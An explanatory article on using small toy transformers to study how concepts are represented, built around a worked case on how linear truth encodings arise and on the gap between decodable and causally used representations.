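# Toy Transformers as a Method for Studying How Concepts Are Represented and Used

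## What a toy transformer is and how it is studied

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. Its developers write the training procedure, and training produces the millions or billions of unlabelled numbers that determine its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain from those numbers how a network arrives at its outputs.

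A toy transformer is a transformer small enough to analyse in full, trained on data generated by a rule the researcher chose. Knowing the rule, the researcher can look for it inside the trained network and test whether the network computes with it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* to give one explanation of why language models separate true from false statements internally. They trained a very small transformer that does the same and worked out how it does so. If the approach works for truth, it may work for other concepts too, such as numbers or the positions of pieces on a board.

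### The parts of a transformer

An invented island has two equally common seasons, wet and dry. A weather diary from the island records seven days, each as *rain* or *sun*, but not the season. The probability of rain each day is 0.8 in the wet season and 0.2 in the dry season. A transformer trains on thousands of these diaries and learns to predict each day's weather from the days before it.

The units of text that a model handles are its tokens. In an ordinary language model they are words or pieces of words; the island model has only two. The first step swaps each token for a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and usually adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the sequence. From there on the model keeps a running vector at each position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A standard layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part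 (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). With $h_{\ell-1}$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Because layers only add to the vector, the final vector is the embedding plus what each component added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as the property that makes transformers open to analysis, since a researcher can take the sum apart and see what each component contributed. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model holds at one position and layer while it processes an input. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed afterwards.

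Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of one or more heads. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to give every position a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position available to it (in a language model, the current one and those before it), and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers separately study how a head sets the weights (the query-key circuit) and what it moves (the output-value circuit). In the island example, a head that gave equal weight to all the days so far, and moved +1 for each *rain* and −1 for each *sun*, would add the share of rainy days minus the share of sunny days to the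 stream.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (the original transformer used one that turns negative numbers into zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The nonlinear function is useful in the island model because the right forecast is not proportional to the balance of days. However many rainy days have gone by, the chance of rain tomorrow never passes 0.8. A feed-forward layer can turn the balance into a forecast that levels off in this way.

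Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard length, in the simplest version by dividing it by its own length. Analysts often fold this step into the neighbouring matrices and ignore it, but it is essential in the truth-encoding model. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last vector into one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The loss for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts all the weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss, without using the season anywhere in the calculation.

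### Three things that share the name

A real toy transformer can be nearly as small as the island model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses a symbolic version of a standard test sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". The vocabulary has six names and two markers. Each sequence contains two names and then repeats one, and the model must predict the other. Only 60 such sequences exist, so every training batch included all of them. The residual stream is eight numbers wide, and the models have no feed-forward layer or normalisation.

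With a single attention head, the model narrowed six names to the two in the sequence but gave each a probability of about one half. With two heads in the same layer, it reached perfect accuracy, and Adhikari could roughly explain why. One head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the two names' vectors (right plus wrong), and the other's pointed mostly along their difference (right minus wrong). Adding the outputs cancels the wrong name and doubles the right one. The split is not exact, since the second head's output also leans somewhat towards the sum, but these two terms account for the whole model's behaviour.

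People also use the word "toy" for transformers whose weights were written directly instead of learned. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains an open contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy, with separate tables for trained and hand-coded entries. A hand-coded entry proves that the architecture can represent addition, but doesn't show whether training would find that solution. Software can also write the weights. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses compiled models as a reference and trains new networks, of two to six layers, to carry out the same program in different ways. Idealised models are similar, in that the researcher fixes most of the parts and works out the rest with pencil and paper. Ravfogel and colleagues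 use one alongside their fully trained models.

Some toy models are not transformers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which asks whether a network's behaviour ever fits only one mechanistic explanation, ran its experiments on small feed-forward networks without attention. The paper concedes that the problem it found might not arise in large language models, but argues that anyone who thinks so must show why it would disappear. Researchers can learn general lessons about explanation from such networks, but little about how a transformer carries information from one token to another. Trained toy transformers are the relevant models for studying that.

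### The method, step by step

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two directions of interpretability research. Researchers either take a network apart and then try to find out what each part does, or start from a concept and search the network for something that corresponds to it. Those who study toy transformers start from a concept, because they put it into the data themselves, and end by working out what the network's parts do.

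The researcher first chooses a latent variable to study, meaning a quantity that shapes the data but never appears as a token. On the island, it is the season. The researcher then writes a data-generating process, the rule that produces the training sequences from the hidden variable, which must make knowing the variable lower the loss. This is easy to check in advance. A forecaster who ignores the season can do no better than fifty-fifty, which gives a loss of 1 bit per day. One who knows the season has a loss of 0.72 bits, so tracking the season can lower the loss by at most 0.28 bits. A model can achieve part of that reduction by inferring the season from earlier days. After three rainy days in a row, the odds are 64 to 1 for the wet season, and the best forecast for the fourth day is a 79 percent chance of rain. If the season had affected only the colour of the ink, tracking it would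 not have lowered the loss, and training would not have favoured learning it.

Researchers then train the model, usually several times from different random starting weights, and look for a representation, which is a systematic relation between the activations and the values of the variable. They mostly use two tools. A linear probe is a linear function fitted to read a variable out of activations. For the island, it would be a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, with weights chosen so that the sum is high for wet-season diaries and low for dry-season ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, so a plot of the first two or three shows how the activations are arranged. After three days of island weather, the plot might show four clusters in a row, one for each possible number of rainy days. This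 arrangement is called the representational geometry, and it can be a line, a circle or something more elaborate. PCA can miss the season, because the largest variation among the activations may have nothing to do with it. A probe that works shows that the season is decodable from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

The researcher also looks for the circuit, the set of components and connections that computes the representation. The researcher finds candidates by inspecting the weights and attention patterns, then tests them by ablation, which means removing a component or direction from the model, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and seeing what stops working. Suppose the island model has one layer, and the candidate is the head that averages over past days. Without that head, the final position contains only the latest day's weather. The best possible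 forecast from one rainy day is 68 percent, so the model should lose the extra confidence it gained from seeing three rainy days.

Interventions on the representation itself then test whether it is causally used, that is, whether changing it changes the output in the way the hypothesis predicts. Activation patching replaces an activation, or part of one, with the corresponding activation from another input. The researcher runs the model on three sunny days, where it should forecast rain with a probability of 21 percent, and swaps in the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction from a run on three rainy days. If the model reads the season from that direction, the forecast should climb towards 79 percent. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to shift the model's behaviour, commonly the difference between two averages:

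$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{wet}} - \mu_{\text{dry}}),$$

where $\mu_{\text{wet}}$ and $\mu_{\text{dry}}$ are the mean activations for the two seasons and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Every diary should now draw a rainier forecast. Barez and colleagues caution that steering can succeed by a side route, because the added vector may disturb several things at once, so a successful shift is evidence of causal influence and no more than that.

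The last step is to look for the same representation in a larger model. Nobody can analyse the larger model in full, so researchers use the toy model to predict what they should find there. A probe at some layer should find the variable, the activations should have a similar geometry, and steering along that geometry should change the output as predicted.

### What the small model gains and gives up

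The most obvious advantage is that the researcher knows the right answer. The generator records the season of every diary, so the labels for a probe contain no errors, and the researcher can compute how accurate a perfect probe would be. After three days, that accuracy is about 90 percent, because the diary's evidence points to the wrong season one time in ten. Researchers mostly lack such reference points for large models. Webb and Ramapuram (2026), in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, gave GPT-5 the same programming tasks as their own small transformer and found that GPT-5's reasoning drew on priors from training that outsiders could not identify. They argue that this rules out the large model for studies that depend on how a task relates to the training data.

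The researcher also controls the training data and can retrain the model. If the island model represents the season because doing so helps prediction, then bringing the two rain probabilities closer together should weaken that representation, and a researcher can test this in an afternoon. Webb and Ramapuram spent less than 200 dollars on computing to train their model. Barez and colleagues write that, at realistic scale, controlled changes to training data would give the strongest evidence about how data affects a model, but researchers seldom make them because of the cost. The exception they single out is three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, trained on differently filtered versions of a corpus. Synthetic data is also unlimited and clean. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that this lets models about the size of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, acquire complex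 skills they might not otherwise develop.

Researchers can know the rule a toy model is trained on without knowing how the model will carry it out, and they have been surprised by the methods they found. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

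Findings from a toy transformer may not carry over to large models, because the researcher leaves so much out of the training data. In the island example, the model has one thing worth tracking and plenty of room to track it. A large model has to fit a vast number of concepts into the same activations, and it may solve the same task differently. Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-2 small finds the missing name through a chain of several classes of attention heads, with later heads using the output of earlier ones. Adhikari's toy model needs only two heads in one layer, and their outputs simply add. Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complicated than the task requires because those models have so many other tasks to serve. But the toy model also had an easier task, with only six names, two fixed orders and none of the variety of real sentences, so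 the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

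## A worked case: telling true from false statements

A linear probe on a large language model's activations can usually separate true statements from false ones. One probe often works across very different subjects, so that "2 + 2 = 4" and "The capital city of France is Rome" fall on opposite sides of the same dividing plane. Practitioners hope to use this to reduce models' factual errors. The probe's success does not explain why training produces such a plane or what calculation puts a statement on one side of it, so Ravfogel and colleagues built their toy transformer to find out.

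### Why tracking truth lowers the loss

They propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis to explain why the plane appears. The hypothesis is that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that tracks whether the first claim is false can therefore predict the second one better.

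They looked for this clustering in MAVEN-FACT, a corpus of articles whose annotators labelled whether each mentioned event happened. About 2.1 percent of the 71,274 events with a definite label were marked false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false with a probability of 0.00044. The measured probability was 0.0009, about twice as high. This is fairly thin support, because "false" in such labelling schemes normally means that the text presents the event as not having happened. The event in "The storm did not reach the coast" would be labelled false even if the sentence is true. The clustering of denied events is therefore at best a proxy for the clustering of false claims.

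In the toy data, this tendency holds in every example. Each training example is a sequence of four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. A subject token stands for a whole phrase such as "the capital of France", and an attribute token for an answer such as "Paris". Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. For each sequence, the generator draws a hidden bit $T$. With probability $\rho$, the truth rate, $T$ is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, $T$ is 0 and the generator picks both attributes at random from the whole list.

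When the model predicts $y'$, it has already received $x$ and $y$. If it has memorised the right attributes, it can compare $y$ with $g(x)$ and infer $T$ almost with certainty, since a random attribute is rarely right.

Suppose the truth rate is 0.99 and there are 512 attributes. A forecaster who ignores the first statement should always give $g(x')$ a probability of about 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 over the list. On a false sequence this forecast costs about 15.6 bits, whereas a forecaster who knows that the attribute is random pays only 9. Knowing $T$ therefore saves 6.6 bits on one sequence in a hundred and almost nothing on the others, which averages out at about 0.08 bits. As the list of attributes grows, the average saving approaches the binary entropy of the truth rate:

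$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The saving is largest, at 1 bit, when the truth rate is 0.5. When the truth rate is 0.99, the saving is small, and nearly all of it comes from the rare false statements.

### How a mismatch becomes a signal

To find the mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues simplified the transformer until they could read its weights directly. The simplified model has no feed-forward layer, and its one attention head always averages over the positions so far. Training changes only one matrix, $W$, which determines what each token contributes to the average. Each token has its own input axis $e$ and a separate output axis $u$, which the unembedding uses to compute that token's score. No two tokens share an axis, so each entry of $W$ is the amount that one token adds to or subtracts from one axis.

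They trained this model on 20 subjects with a truth rate of 0.8, and $W$ settled into a regular pattern:

$$We_x=-\alpha_1e_x+\beta_1u_{g(x)},\qquad We_y=\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2u_y.$$

All four coefficients are positive, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject whose correct attribute is $y$. A subject raises the score of its correct attribute, an attribute raises the score of the subject it belongs to, and each lowers its own score.

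When all four coefficients are 1, "the capital of France" contributes "Paris" minus "the capital of France". If the next token is "Paris", it contributes "the capital of France" minus "Paris", and the two contributions cancel. If the next token is "Rome", it contributes "the capital of Italy" minus "Rome". Nothing cancels, so four terms of length 1 remain, each on its own axis. The squared length of the sum is therefore 0 for the true statement and 4 for the false one. With other coefficients, the false statement's squared length is larger by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2+2\beta_1\beta_2$, which is always positive.

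Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. At the second subject, $x'$, the residual stream holds the input vector for $x'$, a marker for the third position, and one third of the sum of the three tokens' contributions. With the coefficients set to 1, and leaving out the terms that $W$ adds for positions, the squared length of this vector is 14/9 after a true statement and 2 after a false one. The correct second attribute scores 1/3 in both cases. Normalisation divides that score by the vector's length, which is 1.25 after a true statement and 1.41 after a false one, giving 0.27 and 0.24 respectively.

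This small gap widens as the coefficients grow. The simplified model multiplies the normalised scores by about nine before the softmax. On the same assumptions, very large coefficients would give the right second attribute a probability of about 94 percent after a true statement and 35 percent after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that, after a false statement, the right attribute of the *first* subject ties with that of the second. The ideal prediction in that case would give every attribute equal probability, which the simplified model only approximates. The researchers compare the effect with the "confidence neurons" that Stolfo and colleagues described in language models in 2024, which also regulate confidence through normalisation.

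The same division creates the plane that a probe finds. Before normalisation, no linear function can separate true from false in this model. Each token contributes the same amount whatever its partner is, so the vectors for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same sum as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". A linear function must then have the same total on both pairs, so it cannot be high for both true statements and low for both false ones. After normalisation, a single coordinate is enough to separate them. In the example with coefficients of 1, the position marker goes from 1 in every sequence to 0.80 after a true statement and 0.71 after a false one.

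Ravfogel and colleagues also show how training produces this pattern. In a version without position markers, two large training steps on predicting $y$ from $x$, followed by one on predicting $y'$, are enough. The first step creates the lookup from subject to attribute. Normalisation divides the vector by its total length, so later steps can raise the correct answer's score by removing everything else from the vector. When the model predicts $y'$, anything left from the first statement is clutter. In a true sequence $y$ identifies $x$, so training can make the contribution of $y$ cancel the clutter from $x$. The derivation barely depends on false sequences, and the pattern appears even at a truth rate of 1. In the simplified model, then, the ability to detect false statements is a by-product of removing clutter left by true ones.

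### The fully trained model

The next version trains everything, including the embeddings and the attention. It has one layer with one head, a width of 256, 512 subjects and 512 attributes. At a truth rate of 0.99, it memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. It then gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even after a false first statement, although the correct attribute almost never appeared there.

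A probe for truth at $x'$ began to work only after about 7,500 batches, and then quite abruptly. The model's confidence on false sequences fell at roughly the same time. By then the model had processed around a million sequences, only some 10,000 of them false. One would expect a delay, because false sequences were so rare that the incentive to detect them was small, and because the mechanism has nothing to compare until the lookup is in place. Higher truth rates made the delay longer.

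The model's internals largely matched the theory. The head roughly averaged $x$ and $y$. Along the first principal component, each subject's embedding was roughly the negative of its correct attribute's embedding, so the two cancelled when averaged. The probe did no better than chance before normalisation but worked after it. Ravfogel and colleagues scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one (0.5 is chance). Across models 64 to 256 numbers wide, with 512 to 4,096 subjects, the AUC at $x'$ was between 0.75 and 0.96. At a width of 32, it stayed at chance. Most of the evidence that the trained model uses the signal comes from timing, as the model's confidence fell when the probe began to work.

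The circuit varied between models. In four out of five runs with three layers, the first layer encoded truth at the first attribute, and the second layer copied it to $x'$. Training the embeddings also made the pattern in the weights less clear, because the embeddings then stored some of the memorised facts.

The results disagree most clearly with the theory at a truth rate of exactly 1. The simplified model develops a truth direction there, but the fully trained model does not, though it still does at 0.999. Attention seems to explain the difference. If every sequence is true, the first statement does not help predict the second attribute, and the trained head learns to attend only to $x'$. Nothing from $x$ and $y$ then reaches that position, so there is nothing to cancel. Ravfogel and colleagues derive this shift in attention mathematically, but their calculation does not explain why attention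 stays on the first statement when a few sequences are false. Presumably the false sequences make the first statement useful for predicting the second attribute. If so, co-occurrence matters because it keeps the model attending to the first statement, which the theory of the simplified model assumes.

### From single tokens to real sentences

CounterFact is a collection of simple factual sentences, such as which language a person speaks. Ravfogel and colleagues joined these sentences in pairs, both true or both false, and made the false ones by replacing the correct attribute with another of the same kind. They then trained small transformers, with two heads and a feed-forward part in each layer, on one kind of fact at a time. The models again memorised quickly, developed a linear encoding of truth later, and became less confident on false pairs. By the end of training, a probe could separate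 true from false almost perfectly in the final layer. The result therefore also holds with feed-forward layers and ordinary words. The experiment does not test whether models would learn to encode truth from natural text for the same reason, because the researchers again paired true sentences with true ones and false with false.

Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, was trained on natural text. Researchers gave it statements about the languages people speak, each preceded by true or false sentences of the same kind. The right answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts such a drop, but a simpler tendency to continue a pattern of wrong answers would also cause one.

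They then tried steering Llama. In its middle and late layers, a probe separated true from false statements with over 95 percent accuracy. At layer 11, where the probe did best, they pushed activations from the false average towards the true one, with a strength $\alpha$ of 3. The right answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. This is evidence that the direction influences the output, but it doesn't show how Llama computes the direction.

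Evidence from a large model goes against the toy model on that point. Ravfogel and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. They measured how many test facts it completed correctly and how well a probe could detect whether the preceding context was true. After 1,000 steps, Pythia completed under 1 percent of the facts correctly, and the probe was near chance. After 10,000 steps, it completed 55 percent, and the probe's AUC was 0.67. By the end of training, these figures had risen to 88 percent and 0.83. The truth signal continued to improve after most of the memorisation, but the two overlapped, with no abrupt second phase. More importantly, they found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth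 direction, and Pythia's seems to have developed differently.

### One relation and random errors

The toy data contain only one relation between subjects and attributes. In real text, the same person has a birthplace, an occupation and a native language, so a model must select the right fact before making any comparison. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies several relations, but for recalling facts rather than judging truth. It finds that learned embeddings can store the facts themselves, an alternative to storing them in an associative memory (a lookup table in a weight matrix). Real facts also constrain one another. For example, if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. The toy data don't require a model to follow such constraints.

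The errors are also unrealistic because the generator spreads them evenly over all the attributes, so no single wrong answer is common. In this model, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject. If a corpus repeated a popular myth more often than the fact, the lookup would store the myth, and the same mechanism would mark the fact as false.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the effect of consistent errors by training small transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how the models divided probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones his generator could produce, so 50 percent meant no preference. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent, and smaller models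 showed no preference for it. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the correct solution's share stayed between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 percent to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. When a different false rule corrupted only the first multiplication, the models did prefer the correct solution, so consistency alone does not decide the outcome. Krestnikov measured outputs and did not look for a truth direction inside the models, but his results suggest that random errors, the only kind in the toy data, are unusually easy for training to filter out.

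Two other papers describe truth directions in pretrained models that are more complicated than the toy model's. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a single axis with a full linear probe in small language models. As the share of facts the model cannot produce rises, the single axis performs worse relative to the probe. This is consistent with the idea that detecting a falsehood depends on recalling the fact. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes for simple factual statements work in early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic work only much later. A lookup followed by one comparison does not obviously explain the arithmetic result.

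In the simplified toy model, a false context moves an activation along a fixed direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that in pretrained models, added context can rotate the direction itself. The truth directions with and without context are almost at right angles in early layers and become more alike in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle between them settles if the context agrees with what the model has stored and grows if the context contradicts it.

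## The difference between decodable and used

The evidence that Ravfogel and colleagues' fully trained model uses its truth signal is mostly about timing. Two things can change at the same time without one causing the other, so stronger claims need other evidence. Researchers often conflate four claims about a variable: that it is decodable, that the model computes it, that the model's output depends on it, and that the task is solvable because of its geometry.

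To show that a variable is decodable, a researcher only needs a probe that recovers it from new inputs. In the island model, today's weather is perfectly decodable at today's position because the token's embedding already contains it, before the model does any further computation.

To show that the model has learned to compute a variable, the researcher has to rule out that the variable was decodable without training the model. The probe should do better on the trained model than on either the raw inputs or the same network with its random starting weights. For example, an attention head with small random weights attends about equally to every day, so a probe may recover the share of rainy days so far before the model has been trained. The best evidence is a set of components that learned to produce the variable during training.

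Showing that a model uses a decodable concept requires an intervention, ideally swapping activations and checking that the output changes to the predicted value. An intervention that only worsens the model's performance is weaker evidence, because many changes can do that. Researchers have swapped activations that represent board positions in game-playing models.

The claim about geometry is the hardest to establish. One model could represent its island diaries along a line from dry to wet while another represented them as scattered, unrelated points, and both could forecast well if their later layers suited the arrangement. To show that a model relies on its arrangement, the researcher has to either change the arrangement while keeping the information and see performance fail, or derive from the weights a later step that works only with that arrangement. Ravfogel and colleagues took the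 second approach for the normalisation step in their simplified model.

### Matching brackets

A string of brackets such as ([{}]) is balanced if every opening bracket has a matching closing one in the right order. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must identify the most recently opened bracket that is still open, which computer scientists call the top of the stack. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on such strings, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. When the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back, the models chose the right closing bracket 98.2 to 100 percent of the time.

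They probed for the top of the stack, depth and distance. Depth is the number of brackets still open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example above. Distance is the number of steps between two tokens in the tree that the nesting forms. A probe on the residual stream identified the top of the stack with 100 percent accuracy. For depth, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values was 0.67. For distance it was only 0.35, and the probe's squared error was larger than if it had always guessed the average. Distance is decodable only in the weak sense that the probe gets the ordering roughly right.

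Removing the probe's depth directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy on harder versions of the task. Removing the eight directions most aligned with distance lowered it by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. For the top of the stack, Sharma and colleagues intervened on attention instead. In the second layer, a closing bracket normally places at least about 98 percent of its attention on the matching opener. Blocking this one connection lowered accuracy by an average of 96.7 points across four harder versions of the task, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. With the matching connection blocked, accuracy was about 5 percent with 20 kinds of bracket and 2 to 3 percent with 40, which is what guessing would give.

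Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models use the top of the stack, while depth and distance are merely decodable. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker because they tested the variables with different kinds of intervention. Removing the top-of-stack probe's direction from the residual stream again had a much smaller effect than blocking attention, although no model can choose the right bracket without this information. A small effect in the residual-stream test therefore doesn't show that the model can do without a variable.

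The probes read the output of the final block, after attention has already retrieved the opener, so removing directions there cannot show whether attention needed them to find it. Sharma and colleagues also removed probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys, and attention to the matching opener fell by 0.78 to 0.89. This suggests that the attention head uses something that overlaps with what the probes found, although they give no figure for random directions. The safer conclusion is that the model's last step does not need the probes' depth and distance directions, and that its answer depends almost entirely on one attention connection.

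### Digits in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with a textbook algorithm, so that they could look for each of its intermediate results. Their model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from zero at the right, and must output that digit of $N$ in base $B$:

$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^{D}}\right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

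For $N=725$, $B=7$ and $D=1$, we divide 725 by $7^1=7$ to get about 103.57, which rounds down to 103. Dividing 103 by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, so the digit is 5. This is correct, since 725 is 2054 in base 7 ($725=2\cdot343+0\cdot49+5\cdot7+4$).

They trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of number and base absent from training. They then decoded every step of the formula with probes, scored by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. At the token for $D$, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 1.00 for $B^D$ and 0.96 for the quotient, before and after rounding. The final answer became decodable late, at the output positions, with an $R^2$ of 0.94.

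Being able to decode the quotient at the token for $D$ does not establish that the model calculates it there and sends it on to the output. A linear function of $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone reached only 0.50 for the quotient, so the network clearly adds something, but much of what it adds was there before training. The intermediate results were substantially decodable in untrained copies of the networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training. At the layer where training improved the quotient's score most, it closed about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

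Darade and Thorat tested what the output positions take from the token for $D$ by replacing only the keys and values that these positions read there with those from a second prompt, the donor. In the example, a donor with $N=732$ has a rounded quotient of 104 and an answer of 6. If the output positions read the quotient from this token, the swap should push the model's answer from 5 towards 6. The answer never changed with donors that differed only in $N$ or only in $B$. With donors that differed only in $D$, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The output positions therefore get the requested position from this token but do not use the quotient there, although a probe can read it.

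Attention ablations fit this account. Blocking the output positions from reading the token for $D$ in layers 4 to 9 (counting from 0) left accuracy at 99.75 percent, but blocking layers 1 to 9 reduced it to 35.06 percent. The output mostly depends on what this token holds in the earliest layers. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task. With about a fifth of the connections, the models still got 93.40 percent right, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ travelled to the output mostly by separate routes.

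The model could still use the formula by calculating a quotient at the output positions, where Darade and Thorat did not break down the computation. They claim only that the quotient decodable at the token for $D$ is not the information the output uses from that token.

### When patching works and probing does not

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the opposite mismatch in a vision transformer. The model cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and reads out its answer from a special token called CLS. Huang and Chang fine-tuned it on synthetic images to count between one and ten black shapes, but it is not a toy transformer, because its developers had first trained it on photographs.

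Researchers ran a shape-counting model on an image with two shapes and copied the activation at one shape's patch into the same place in an image containing only that shape. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from "one" to "two", even though the patch looked the same in both images. The activation must have carried information about the rest of the image, yet probes on such patches recovered the count poorly in those layers. In the final layers, the same kind of probe was over 90 percent accurate, but swapping the activations no longer affected the answer.

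The CLS token showed a similar delay. Probes could decode the count from it with over 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to CLS in the middle layers, so later layers overwrite a patched value. By the end, CLS no longer takes information from the image patches containing the shapes, so the count decodable from those patches can't affect the answer. Large language models can similarly form a structure from a prompt but be unable to apply it.

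The probes' poor performance does not show that the middle layers lack the information. Probing required picking the right count out of ten, whereas patching only required switching the model from one answer to another. The probes were also trained on just 750 images, with 768-dimensional activations, which makes overfitting likely. The information may also be imprecise. When the original image had three or four shapes, patching a single shape's activation into an image with only that shape raised the answer to two, never to the full count. A rough signal spread over several image patches would explain both results.

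### What can go wrong with an intervention

Interventions can also mislead, and the most familiar reason is redundancy. If two components carry the same variable, removing one may change nothing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one set of attention heads in a large language model is removed, others become more important. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation for individual heads too, though it was imperfect and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing components are already active in the intact model, so removing their counterpart only exposes them and doesn't trigger a reaction to damage, as the name "self-repair" suggests.

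Redundancy occurs in very small models as well. Sharma and colleagues also trained four two-layer transformers to make a verb agree with its subject. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance. The fourth still worked because the verb also attended to the subject in the first layer, and it failed only when they blocked both connections.

An intervention can also push activations outside their normal range, where the model may behave in ways it otherwise never does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A network receives four numbers and assigns an input to class A if this score is above zero:

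$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The class-A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. The class-B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. The last of the three terms is zero for all four activations, so the network never uses it.

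A researcher now steers from B to A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two terms are still zero, but the last is $0.5+0.5-1+0.5=0.5$. The network switches to class A as the researcher predicted, but through a unit that plays no part in its normal behaviour.

It is less clear how often this happens in real models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent pathways like this one in four language models. They then used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to swap to produce a predicted output. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81 to 100 percent of the method's successes depended on the planted pathways when those pathways were of a kind visible in single units. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful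 interventions relied on unusual activity in single units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one demanding test, which barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. So methods that optimise for success readily find such pathways where they exist, but unmodified models may contain few. The low figures may be too low, because the test can miss pathways that keep every unit within its usual range.

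A probe's direction may also differ from the direction the model uses. A probe can use anything that correlates with the variable, including traces that no later layer uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive.

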